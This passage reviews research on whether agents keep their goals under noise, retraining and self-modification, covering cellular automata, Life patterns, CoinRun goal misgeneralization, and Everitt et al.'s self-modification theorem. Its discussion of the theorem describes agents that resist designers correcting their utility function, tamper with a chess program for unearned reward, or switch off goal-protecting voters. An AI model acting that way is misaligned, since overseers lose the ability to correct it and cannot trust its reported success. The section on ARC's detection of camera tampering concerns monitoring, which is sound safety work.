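Both theorems show that a world can preserve a stored bit despite continual noise. An agent also needs a part that reads the bit and acts on it, and something outside itself to act on.

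Toom's rule erases any finite pattern on a uniform background, because such a pattern is indistinguishable from a patch of errors. Life's block, for example, would disappear in three steps. So the rule that protects the bit would also destroy any finite agent that tried to use it.

Gács's automaton is more promising because its colonies compute the next states of the cells they simulate. A designer could in principle run an agent's program on one of the simulated levels and let the stored bit choose the agent's goal. To test whether the goal persists, the designer would still have to give the agent a target outside its memory and check which way it moves. The 2024 simulation held only a fixed pattern of addresses and ages, so it contained no agent to test.

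### Trained repair

A neural cellular automaton gets its rule from training. Every cell holds several numbers and runs the same small neural network, which computes the cell's new numbers from its current ones and those of its neighbours. Alexander Mordvintsev and three colleagues introduced the method in 2020 to grow a picture, such as a lizard, from a single cell. Training compares the grown picture with the target and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. To make the picture last, training also starts some runs from pictures grown in earlier runs. It erases parts of some of these, and the network learns to grow the missing parts back.

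In *Towards Self-Organized Control* (2021), Variengien, Pontes-Filho and colleagues trained such an automaton to act as well as repair itself. Its grid of 32 by 32 cells controlled a simulated cart with a pole balanced on top. Eight fixed input cells, two per measurement, received the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and turning speed. The automaton then ran for 50 to 60 steps, and the cart was pushed left or right depending on which of two output cells had the higher value.

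The network had 1,854 adjustable numbers. During training, Variengien and colleagues replaced a disc of cells with random values in half of the stored grids. They then tested one trained automaton 100 times under each of six conditions and counted how many pushes it made before the pole fell or the cart hit a wall:

| Average number of pushes | No damage | Damage just after new measurements | Damage at any time |
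|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updates | 13,273 | 2,598 | 392 |
| Noise in every update | 1,296 | 740 | 346 |

In the middle column, a damaged disc appeared on average once every two pushes, so with ordinary updates the automaton withstood about 1,300 discs before it failed. As in training, it always had at least 50 steps to recover before the next push. In the last column, discs appeared half as often but could appear just before a push, and the automaton withstood only about 100. It had learned to repair a certain kind of damage given enough time, and it did much worse when the timing was unfamiliar. The results varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 60% of the average in all six conditions.

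Duplicate inputs didn't always protect the automaton. When updates were noisy and damage came just after new measurements, deleting one of the two cells for the pole's angle did no harm, but deleting the other cut the average number of pushes from 740 to 54. This suggests that the automaton depended mainly on that second cell.

Another test removed both inputs for the cart's position. Without noise or damage, the automaton still lasted 3,927 pushes on average. Training had rewarded it for keeping the cart near the centre as well as the pole upright, but the score counts only the pushes before a failure. The automaton may have lost part of its goal without these inputs, and the score would hardly show it. Recording how far the cart strayed from the centre would help, although straying could also mean that the automaton was still trying to centre a cart it could no longer locate.

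In all these tests, the damage changed the numbers in the cells but never the network that the cells run. The network determines which picture grows back or which way the cart moves, so the damage never reached the main place where the goal is stored. Trained repair resembles Toom's rule in this respect, because noise doesn't change the update rule there either. To test damage to the stored goal, an experiment would have to alter the network in some cells and see whether their neighbours could repair it.

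The cart and the pole are outside the grid as well. Variengien and colleagues suggest training an automaton that maintains its own shape and moves around, which would be much closer to an embedded agent. They also tried a version that grows along a gradient towards a target cell, but they report no scores for it.

### Flint's smiley face

Life's rule does not correct errors, and it often spreads them. If each cell flipped with probability 0.01 per step, an eater and its border of dead cells would go ten steps without a flip only about 6% of the time. Even without random flips, gliders and debris keep hitting patterns on a crowded board.

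Flint (2021), in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, asks whether a pattern could withstand this noise and go on to shape the entire board. Suppose the board has $10^{30}$ rows and $10^{30}$ columns. The designer chooses the starting pattern in one corner, a $10^{20}$ by $10^{20}$ square that contains only one in every $10^{20}$ of the board's cells. All the other cells start at random, and the designer doesn't know their states. The goal is for the board to look like a giant smiley face after $10^{60}$ steps.

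Readers soon found starting boards on which this can't work. If the opposite corner contains the same pattern turned by 180 degrees, and the rest of the board is empty, the board will always keep that symmetry, so it can never become a smiley face, which lacks it. Flint therefore requires success on only 99% of random boards. The final board also needs only to resemble a smiley face, because some exact boards can't arise from any earlier board.

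In this test the target set is far outside the agent's own body, and the agent must keep its goal for an extremely long time. Flint thinks one way to succeed would be to build an AI in the corner, with sensors, a model of the board and the means to act on it. His stronger claim, which he calls the AI hypothesis, is that any pattern that gains this kind of control over a much larger region does so through recognisably AI-like perception, cognition and action.

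Several readers disagreed. A random board settles into ash, a scattering of small motionless and blinking patterns, and ash is much the same everywhere. If any method can clear it, a designer could build that method into the starting pattern, along with instructions for drawing the face, and the pattern would not need to learn or plan. Flint replied that matter in our universe is also spread fairly evenly, yet rearranging it on a large scale seems to require something like AI. He added that if an unintelligent pattern could do the job in Life, he would want to know what makes our universe different.

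The readers' objection seems right for Life, where the designer knows the laws and the kind of debris in advance. Rival agents are also unlikely to be a problem. A particular pattern of $n$ cells has a $1/2^n$ chance of appearing at any given place on a random board. With $10^{60}$ places, we can expect it to appear somewhere only if $n$ is below $\log_2 10^{60} \approx 199$. A pattern of that size, about a 14-by-14 square, is almost certainly too small to be an agent.

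A pattern that draws the face could have a goal in the sense used here even if it had no intelligence. An experimenter could test for a goal by changing the pattern's drawing instructions and seeing whether it drew a different picture.

### Can anything clear the ash?

The pattern needs empty space before it can draw anything. Life enthusiasts had already experimented with clearing space in a forum thread, *Life inside the game of life*. One of them filled a long strip with random cells, let it settle, and fired gliders into the remaining debris along a single diagonal lane. When the gliders were 200 or 1,000 steps apart, they usually cleared a path, which in some runs reached 10,000 cells. When they were 30 or 100 steps apart, they did not seem to clear one.

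At one glider every 200 steps, each extra cell of path took about 20 gliders, or 4,000 steps. At that rate, a path across Flint's board would take about $4 \times 10^{33}$ steps, a tiny fraction of the $10^{60}$ available, so time isn't the main problem. However, the stream sometimes stopped at an eater or another object that absorbs gliders, and certain common objects can absorb a regular stream for ever. The path was also too narrow to build in. Further tests in January 2015 showed that alternating between two neighbouring lanes, which had looked promising, didn't work.

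A reader of Flint's post later fired gliders slowly along twenty adjacent lanes, hoping each collision would destroy more ash than it created, but the ash built up. Another reader thought the problem was insoluble, because a glider that probes the ash also changes it, often makes it spread, and sets off new gliders in unpredictable directions. A third was more hopeful because Life is not reversible, so debris can disappear without leaving a trace elsewhere.

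By October 2021, forum members had made enough progress that one of them said a working cleaner was much more likely than a year before. He thought it might even draw Flint's face more than 99% of the time, though very slowly. It is unclear whether Flint's post prompted this work. The search was still going on in the summer of 2026. According to *Construction Challenges and Ideas*, another forum thread, someone looking for groups of spaceships that clear ash came across a block that can absorb two spaceships arriving together.

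A cleaner doesn't have to succeed every time if it can copy itself. Suppose each copy either clears a space and builds another copy there, with probability $s$, or sets off an explosion that destroys it. One copy then leaves $2s$ copies on average, so their number tends to grow if $s$ is above one half. A single copy can still fail early. If the copies succeed or fail independently, the line that descends from one copy dies out with probability

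$$\frac{1-s}{s}$$

For $s = 0.6$, this probability is two thirds. Ten copies that start far apart would all die out with probability $(2/3)^{10}$, which is less than 2%.

A reader of Krakovna and Kumar's post suggested that such copies could put walls of ash between themselves, so that an explosion would destroy only one of them and a neighbour could later replace it. Each copy would keep track of its position and stop copying beyond a certain distance, which would limit the size of the self-repairing pattern. In Gács's colonies, too, neighbours repair damage too large for any one unit to handle.

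However, replacing lost copies protects the goal only if each copy passes it on correctly. A collision might alter a copy's drawing instructions but leave its copying machinery intact. All its descendants would then have the wrong goal, and the growing number of copies would look like success. To prevent this, neighbouring copies would have to compare their instructions and correct any that differed.

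### One protected cell

*Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI*, a 2011 discussion, includes the claim that no known structure in Life is robust, since even eaters work only from certain directions. Life enthusiasts have posed several exact problems about robustness. John Conway asked in 1972 whether there is a finite pattern whose central cell never changes, whatever surrounds the pattern. If such patterns existed with both live and dead centres, an agent in Life could store a one-bit goal that nothing outside could alter. A more modest problem is to find a pattern that can absorb any single glider, from any direction, and recover. LifeWiki's *Problem* page still listed both as open in September 2026.

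The problem closest to random noise is whether any pattern with live cells can recover from a flip of any single cell. (The empty board does so trivially.) This was an open problem in 2021. LifeWiki's list doesn't include it, and no solution seems to have appeared since, so it is probably still open.

A motionless candidate would be easy to test because a live cell added more than two cells away from all the others dies at once without affecting them. An experimenter therefore needs to try only the flips inside the pattern or within two cells of it. A pattern that passed still might not survive a second flip that came before it had recovered from the first.

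## Agents that learn or rewrite themselves

In a Game of Life pattern such as the eater, the same few cells make up both the goal and the body, so an experimenter can hardly damage one without damaging the other. In reinforcement learning, someone specifies the agent's objective in advance and the experimenter can measure its skill separately, which makes it easier to tell a changed goal from a lost ability.

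### Agents that try to set a grid's density

In *Control of Cellular Automata by Moving Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bagnoli, Sellami and colleagues put learning agents on a cellular automaton and gave them a target density, the share of all cells that should be live. Each agent sees a three-by-three square and can change only the middle cell. Its strategy is a set of ten probabilities, $P(0)$ to $P(9)$, where $P(m)$ is the chance that it makes the middle cell live when it counts $m$ live cells in the square.

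To learn, the agent flips the middle cell, lets the world run for one step and counts again. If the count has moved towards the target, the agent adjusts $P(m)$ to make that flip more likely. If the count has moved away, the agent makes the flip less likely. If the count is unchanged or has jumped past the target, the agent leaves $P(m)$ as it was.

In a passive world, where cells keep whatever value they receive, the agents soon learn to add live cells when the count is too low and remove them when it is too high. This brings the grid close to the target from any starting density. Bagnoli and colleagues also tried active worlds, which have a rule of their own. One was the Game of Life. In another, any cell without live neighbours flips at every step, and the others stay as they are.

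| World | Target density | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 0.22 | Close to the target |
| Isolated cells flip | 0.6 | As in the passive world |
| Isolated cells flip | 0 | About 0.3 |
| Life | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0 (every cell dies) |
| Life | 0.11 | 0 |
| Life | 1 | About 0.06 |

Left alone, the world with flipping cells doesn't settle below a density of about 0.38. When the target was 0, the agents learned the right response to every count except zero, but 20 of them on a 100-by-100 grid only lowered the density to 0.3. The agents kept the goal but couldn't reach it. The target is part of the learning rule, which nothing on the grid can alter, and their strategy suited it. But if each agent acts once per step, 20 agents can set only 20 of the 10,000 cells before the world's rule updates them all. These changes add up in a passive world, but an active world undoes many of them.

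The failure at 0.01 to 0.03 in Life is weaker evidence. Bagnoli and colleagues explain that nothing the agents do in an empty square brings them closer to the target, because a lone live cell dies at once. But their learning rule would keep $P(0)$ at its starting value of one half even in a passive world. These densities amount to less than 0.3 live cells in a square of nine, so from a count of zero, the next count is either zero again or already past the target, and the rule ignores both cases.

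The attempt to fill Life with live cells is more informative. The agents learned the obvious strategy of making the middle cell live every time, but the density rose only slightly above what Life reaches on its own. In another active world, where isolated cells flip, the agents did as well as in a passive world when the target density was 0.6, which this world can hold by itself. The abstract's claim that the task is impossible in an active world is therefore slightly too strong. But agents can still fail when the world can hold the target density by itself. Life can hold a density of 0.01 to 0.03, and the agents given those targets left the grid empty.

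### Running past the coin

Conversely, an agent can keep its skills in a new situation but pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained neural networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in all 100,000 training levels it lay at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still made their way skilfully to the end of the level and mostly ignored the coin.

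The success rate alone would not show this, because an agent on its way to the right often runs into the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports a repetition of the experiment in which the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often this happens by accident, got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

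An agent that has lost its ability behaves differently. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained agents to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, then moved the bridge by one square. The agents ran into the lava or kept bumping into the same wall until time ran out. Two kinds of agent averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points in a game that awards 50 points for reaching the goal and deducts one for each step.

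Langosco and colleagues also tested a formula for telling the two failures apart. It compares how well an agent's path is predicted by two hypotheses, one that the agent is heading for some square on the map and the other that it is a simple device reacting to whatever is in front of it. The probability of the first hypothesis was 0.9999 for paths that led reliably to the goal's old position and 0.07 for mostly random paths. But these were artificial paths on a 20-by-20 grid, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger worlds.

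Even when an agent clearly has a goal, several descriptions of that goal may fit its behavior. The CoinRun agent could have been trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested which it was by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, so "move right" is the better description.

The agent's network had a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin did not noticeably change it. So the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin. During a test, only the part that chooses moves controls what the agent does, but further training would also use the critic's estimates.

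Other agents learned different substitutes for the intended goal. One that had learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze was then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. Another agent was rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

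### Why moving the coin does not change the goal

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin without training the agent any further, so the same network, with the same weights, ran right before and after the move. If they had put the coin back at the end of the level, the agent would have collected it as reliably as before. "Get the coin" and "run right" led to the same behaviour in training, but to different behaviour once the coin moved. If the agent's goal was to run right, it kept that goal and achieved it.

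A persistence test can therefore go wrong if the experimenter assumes that the agent's goal is the training reward. An experimenter who moved the coin and damaged the network at the same time, with no undamaged agent for comparison, might blame the damage for a preference the agent already had.

Agents are less likely to learn the wrong goal when their training is more varied. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels helped a lot. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah, Varma and colleagues, reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in it.

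*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare exceptions may not be enough to correct a wrong goal. Suppose a mouse trains in mazes where the cheese is in the top right corner 99% of the time. A mouse that always goes to that corner gets at least 99% of the possible reward, so training that maximizes average reward does little to correct it. The paper recommends minimizing the largest regret instead. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets on a level (here, a maze) and the most it could have got there. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse's regret is as large as it can be, however rare those mazes are. The paper proves that an agent which comes close to minimizing its largest regret is robust to this kind of goal misgeneralization. In its experiments, regret-based training methods resisted the wrong goal in cases where training on random levels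 did not. Neither approach can help if the cheese is in the corner in every maze that training can produce, because going to the corner and going to the cheese then always earn the same reward.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Unlike moving a coin, further training changes the agent itself. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. They then retrained copies of these agents to find a different object. This gave them 108 agents, 12 trained once and 96 trained twice. They tested each agent with 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

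The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to score each object for each agent, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. They were right 89.73% of the time. After the second stage, the agents kept some of their attraction to the first goal's colour and shape, even when the second goal had neither. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more attractive, and the second goal's new feature gained less attraction than it otherwise would have.

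Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model. In its simplest form, an object's value to the agent is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on a goal raises that sum to a fixed level and splits the increase between the two features. Suppose the level is 4 and all values start at 0. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the next goal is a red ring, red already contributes 2, so only 2 more are needed, and red and ring gain 1 each. Red is now worth 3, cross 2 and ring 1, which gives the red ring a value of 4 and the red cross a value of 5. The agent therefore still prefers its old goal, although its latest training rewarded only the new one.

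The full model also accounts for some features being easier to learn than others, and for the way training on one feature can affect the value of another. With 57 adjustable parameters, it fitted the behaviour of 298 agents better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried, including one that ignored the first stage of training. A version that ignored only the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to matter less than the example suggests.

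These agents don't fit neatly into the four outcomes from the start of this reference, because their goal neither persisted nor changed completely. To describe them, an experimenter needs a score for each candidate goal. In Brown and Young's experiments, the second stage never showed the agents the old object beside the new one, so they had no reason to give up the old goal. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, so some differences between agents may be due to chance. Shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The result for one pair of features may therefore not hold for another.

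### Editing a network from inside

An experimenter can also change a network's internal activity while it runs, without changing the world or the weights. On the podcast AXRP, Adrià Garriga-Alonso of the research organisation FAR.AI described such an edit to a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck. The network is small, with 1.29 million parameters, and was rewarded during training for solving levels quickly.

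Researchers found that simple classifiers could read the network's plan from its internal state, many steps ahead, as arrows showing where the player and the boxes would go. They also used some of these classifiers to write a completely new plan into the internal state, and the network carried it out. This shows that the plan can control the moves, but Garriga-Alonso gave no figure for how often the edit worked.

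The edit changed the network's plan, which is different from its goal of getting the boxes onto the marked squares. Suppose an experimenter writes in a plan that leads the player away from the boxes, then stops interfering after a few moves. If the network makes a new plan and solves the level, its goal has persisted. If it wanders, the edit may have damaged the goal or the ability to plan, and the experimenter would need further tests to find out which.

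An edit can also change what an agent believes. If an experimenter alters the part of the mouse's network that tracks where the cheese is, the mouse may run to an empty square while still seeking cheese. An edit that made it seek something else would change its goal. To tell the two edits apart, the experimenter could put a different object on the square where the mouse now expects cheese, and put cheese in plain view elsewhere.

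The interviewer, Daniel Filan, compared the Sokoban result with work by Alex Turner that also changed networks' internal activity during a run. Turner's networks controlled a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. As Filan understands Turner's view, such a network contains several competing drives, for example one towards the cheese and one away from it, and the strongest determines what the mouse does. Weakening one drive would then let another determine the mouse's behaviour without creating a new goal.

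Garriga-Alonso thought Turner's view was broadly correct, and that a trained network might well contain a simple drive to go right alongside other goals. He expected more planning in Sokoban because mistakes there are often permanent, whereas a mouse in a maze can turn back. If he is right, replacing the plan might completely redirect a network that plans, while the same kind of edit might only shift the balance between drives in a network like the maze solver.

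### Whisky and gold

In all these cases, somebody else changes the agent, but Leike and colleagues built a small world where the agent can change itself. Gold worth 50 points lies at the far end, and a flask of whisky on the way is worth 5. The agent loses one point with every step. Once it drinks the whisky, it takes a random action 90% of the time, so it usually needs much longer to reach the gold.

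Leike and colleagues trained the same type of agent, called Rainbow, with two learning rules. Both rules estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After a step that brings reward $r$ and leads to situation $s'$, they move the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \quad\text{(Q-learning)} \qquad\qquad r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') \quad\text{(Sarsa)}$$

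Here $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best next action, whereas Sarsa uses the action $a'$ that the agent actually takes.

Suppose the route past the flask takes 6 steps, a detour around it takes 8, and a drunk agent needs 40 on average. Ignoring $\gamma$, Q-learning values the whisky route at 50 + 5 − 6 = 49, as if the agent could still walk straight after drinking, and the detour at 42. Sarsa accounts for the staggering and values the whisky route at only 50 + 5 − 40 = 15. As this reasoning predicts, the Q-learning agent drank the whisky and the Sarsa agent learned to avoid it. But when Q-learning looked three steps ahead instead of one before using its estimate, the agent quickly learned to leave the flask alone.

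The whisky damages the agent's ability and leaves its goal intact. A drunk agent still values the gold as much as before, and its non-random actions still aim at it. The task therefore tests whether an agent avoids harming itself, which may help protect its goal but is not the same as protecting it. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) used a smaller version in which the random actions tend to lead away from the gold. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) has since used the task with language-model agents, and *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes the flask to its agent only as an "item" worth 5 points.

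### When an agent has no reason to change its goal

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked what an ideal agent would do if it could rewrite its goal at any time. The goal is a utility function $u$, which gives every history of actions and observations a number between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent chooses both an action and its next utility function.

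Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type in a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it values the future. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then.
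- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it changes in itself.
- A *realistic* agent also judges the future by its present utility function, but correctly predicts how a change would affect its later actions.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, so a steady utility of $x$ per step has a discounted total of $x/(1-0.9) = 10x$. An agent that plays good chess earns an average of 0.5 per step under the original utility function, while one that no longer minds losing plays carelessly and earns 0.1.

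| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching to "always 1" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps the goal |

The ignorant agent resembles the Q-learner that drinks the whisky, since both overlook how a change in themselves will affect what they do later.

For the realistic agent, the value of an action $a$ after a history $h$ is

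$$Q(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,u(h,a,e) + \gamma\, V^{\pi'}(h,a,e)\,\big]$$

where $e$ is the next observation, $\pi'$ is the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that the agent will follow after $a$, and $V^{\pi'}$ is the value of following it, still measured by the present $u$. Suppose $\pi'$ would act worse than the original policy after some observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so this possibility lowers the average, and choosing $\pi'$ is worse than keeping the original policy. An agent that starts with the best policy will therefore never choose a worse one. The same argument applies at the next step, and so on for ever.

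Steve Omohundro argued informally in 2008 that intelligent systems would tend to preserve their goals. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved a version of this for agents that modify themselves only if they strictly gain by it. Everitt and colleagues' result is stronger because it also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily. A realistic agent may still rewrite its code, for example to run faster, but only in ways that serve its original goal equally well.

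The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will play good chess, because the agent might leave its utility function alone and tamper with the chess program to receive the reward for winning without having won. A realistic agent also resists designers who want to correct a mistake in its utility function, because the correction would make things worse by its current standards.

### Damage that nobody chose

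The theorem is about changes that an agent chooses. Everitt and colleagues state that they don't consider what happens if someone else changes the utility function. An embedded agent under noise has this problem, since a stray glider can rewrite its goal without the agent choosing the change.

| Assumption | Effect of random damage |
|---|---|
| The agent chooses every change to its goal or policy | False, because noise can alter the cells that store them |
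| The agent knows what each change will do | False, because it can't predict which cells will flip |
| Observations don't depend on changes inside the agent | Often false, because one collision can alter both the stored goal and the sensors |
| The agent starts with the best policy | Still true at the start, but damage can make the policy worse later |
| The agent judges the future by its present utility function | Can remain true, but the present function may be the damaged one |

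The last assumption can make the damage permanent. If noise replaces the chess player's goal of winning with a goal of losing and leaves the rest of the agent intact, the result is a realistic agent with a new utility function. The argument that the agent would keep its old goal now applies to the new one, so it has no reason to go back and will resist anyone who tries to restore the goal of winning. A goal that nothing repairs is no safer from noise than the single stored bit described earlier, however rational the agent is.

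An agent that could foresee such accidents would have a reason to keep three copies of its goal and a voter, or to stay out of the way of gliders. By its present utility function, a future self with a damaged goal is just as bad as one with a goal it foolishly chose. This argument goes beyond the theorem, whose model contains no accidents. The protection would have to be in place before the damage occurred, and it would have to work without the agent's consent, because an agent whose goal had already changed would have a reason to switch the voter off.

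The agents trained in CoinRun and the mazes are much further from the theorem's assumptions. Their training never gave them a choice about their own goals, so they had no occasion to learn to protect those goals. Brown and Young's agents kept part of an old goal through a second round of training because that training left it in place, not because the agents defended it.

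## How far the results carry over to advanced AI systems

Toy-world studies have produced definitions, measurement methods, numbers, and mechanisms by which an agent keeps or loses a goal. Some of these are much more likely than others to apply to advanced AI. A definition of robustness might hold for any agent. But a glider in its wedge form survives 0.43% of its possible surroundings, and we shouldn't expect to find the same figure in a language model.

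### Definitions that need no boundary

The definitions of robustness and retargetability apply to an advanced AI system as they do to an eater if three premises are true. First, the system is an embedded agent, because it runs on hardware made of the same stuff as its surroundings. Second, the definitions require only a set of states, a rule for what follows each state, and a way to place the agent in different contexts. Third, the system and its surroundings provide all of these.

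*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* adds practical reasons to avoid definitions with a built-in boundary. Krakovna and Kumar don't expect anyone to be able to enforce such a boundary around highly capable agents. They also think agents may emerge unexpectedly in systems where nobody designed how those agents would interact with the world.

The third premise is the weakest. An experimenter can move an eater from one board to another, but can't do the same with a data centre and the economy around it. A software agent is easier to move, because the experimenter can copy it into another simulated setting. But the agent usually exchanges messages with that setting, which restores the boundary between agent and environment that the definition was meant to avoid. The definition still describes what we would like to know about an advanced system, even when nobody can run the full test.

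Another argument is that a definition meant to cover every agent has to cover the ones in Life, so a definition that fails in Life fails in general. Krakovna and Kumar's first attempt failed this way because it made every finite pattern an optimizing system. The argument doesn't apply to definitions that were never meant for Life. Heylighen's requires a constant supply of energy, and Life has no energy, so Life can't refute it. A failure in Life therefore matters most when it doesn't depend on something peculiar to Life. The failure of Krakovna and Kumar's first attempt doesn't, since a ball in a valley also "recovers" from anything that happens on the far side of the planet.

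### What a simulation can prove

Artificial-life researchers have long debated what their simulations can show about real organisms. Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock (2000), in *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments*, discuss the apparently opposed views that a simulation is a thought experiment run on a computer and that it is a realistic imitation of some part of nature. They propose treating simulations as opaque thought experiments, whose consequences follow from the premises but not in an obvious way.

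Toy worlds vary in how opaque they are. A person can work out by hand what happens to a block after each of 16 flips, but hardly anyone could have deduced from Lenia's formula that Orbium turns away from hidden regions. Beisbart (2021) describes the philosopher Paul Humphreys' view that a simulation is opaque roughly because nobody can know all the computational steps between input and output. An experimenter can inspect any single step in a toy world, but there are far too many steps to follow them all.

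If Di Paolo and colleagues are right, a toy experiment is a kind of deduction from a set of rules and a starting state to what happens next. One run can refute a universal claim or show that something is possible, but it can't show how common that thing is outside the simulation.

*Empiricism in Artificial Life* (Silverman and Bullock, 2004) describes some researchers' hope that artificial life can supply new data about living systems and so help separate what is essential to life from the accidents of evolution on Earth. Critics doubt that this can work without a prior definition of life. The same doubt applies to treating Lenia creatures as a sample of agents, because researchers still dispute whether they are agents.

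Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2021), in *The computational philosophy*, argue that simulations are nonetheless better than thought experiments for some philosophical purposes. One advantage is that running a simulation can reveal its author's mistakes. For example, simulated collisions show that an eater usually doesn't absorb what flies at it, though it is easy to imagine that it would.

### Would a robust agent need a model of the world?

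A theorem could apply much more widely than any simulation. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (johnswentworth, 2022) describes the theorem that agent-foundations researchers would most like to have. The conjecture is that any system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a relatively small set of states very probably contains a model of the world and a search process. Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a precise statement and a proof. If the theorem's assumptions held both in Life and in our world, it would cover both a large Life pattern and a data centre.

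The search process would be a part of the system that takes in any goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan. It would interact with the rest of the system only through the goal and the plan. The world model would be a separate part that takes in observations and answers queries from the search process. Proving that a system behaves as if it had these parts would not count toward proving the conjecture, because the conjecture is about the system's internal structure.

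Such a theorem would be very useful for studying goal persistence. A search process that accepts many goals must receive its goal from somewhere, so an experimenter would know there was a goal to look for and could check whether a perturbation had altered it.

In the discussion of the post, Flint suggested several possible counterexamples. A pathogen can set a whole population coughing, and a program that exploits an unknown flaw can take over computers around the world, but neither has a model or makes plans. Adam Jermyn replied that neither is robust, because immune systems adapt and programmers fix flaws. He was less sure about Flint's example of a species that spreads and changes its environment. Natural selection has something like a world model and a planning process, but both extend over many generations.

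Flint also argued that an agent's model and its search could be so entangled that nobody could find either. Suppose an agent must choose where to stand to catch a ball, and wants to minimize its expected squared distance from the landing place. The evidence gives a weight of 0.8 to the ball landing at 0 metres and 0.2 to it landing at 10 metres. An agent with separate parts would store the two weights and calculate that it should stand at 2 metres. Flint's agent instead picks one of the two landing places at random, checks how well it fits the evidence, and moves its planned position slightly towards it, moving further when the fit is better. After many steps it also ends up near 2 metres, but it never stores an overall estimate of where the ball will land. Flint said it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient agents must keep the model and the planning apart.

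Krakovna and Kumar similarly ask whether there are contexts in Life where a pattern must do something like perception to be robust. A robust pattern that did nothing of the kind would be a counterexample within Life. It would also be a warning for a conjecture about the real world, but it might not refute it, because johnswentworth lets a proof use any framework that plausibly fits the real world but requires a disproof to rule out all such frameworks. A disproof must also hold in environments with realistic structure, such as a finite speed of information and laws that are the same everywhere. Life has both features but isn't reversible, so a pattern might succeed there only because debris can vanish without a trace.

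### A glider detector for large models

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) used Life to explain a method intended for large AI models. If a model predicts that a camera will show a safe, happy person, ARC wants to know whether it predicts this because the person will be safe or because someone will have tampered with the camera.

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* replaces the camera with two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal, a distance a glider covers in 100 steps. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps, so if they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps. In the example, this happens on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. A model trained on the sensor readings reproduces the pattern.

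The method looks for an explanation of this excess inside the model, which in the example simulates Life from a random start. An argument that treats all cells as independent predicts no excess. Adding that a glider sometimes appears on the diagonal and meets nothing on its way raises the predicted rate to about 0.004%. The explanation can then be used to judge single cases. If a glider appeared and its path was clear, it caused the two signals; otherwise, something else did.

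A persistence test needs a similar check that the agent's usual pursuit of the goal caused its success. An agent can also reach its target with outside help, like the pigeon that a stranger sends home in a box.

But the method has trouble with unusual causes. If a glider gun happens to form and fires a glider past both sensors, the method would report an anomaly even though the glider is normal, because the explanation assumes that the glider was there at the start. The method might make the same mistake with an agent like Ashby's homeostat, which kept its target by finding a new way to reach it. ARC suggests looking for the latest common cause of the two signals, which would be the glider rather than the gun, but isn't sure this will work.

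ARC chose the Game of Life for its simplicity and thinks the same ideas apply to messier AI systems. It doubts that people could understand such an explanation of a model with trillions of parameters, so it wants to automate the whole check. Its Life example is a calculation on paper with made-up firing rates, so it is no evidence that the method works in large models. The problem with glider guns is more likely to carry over, because it arises even in a world whose laws are fully known.

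### Simple agents, fragile worlds and random noise

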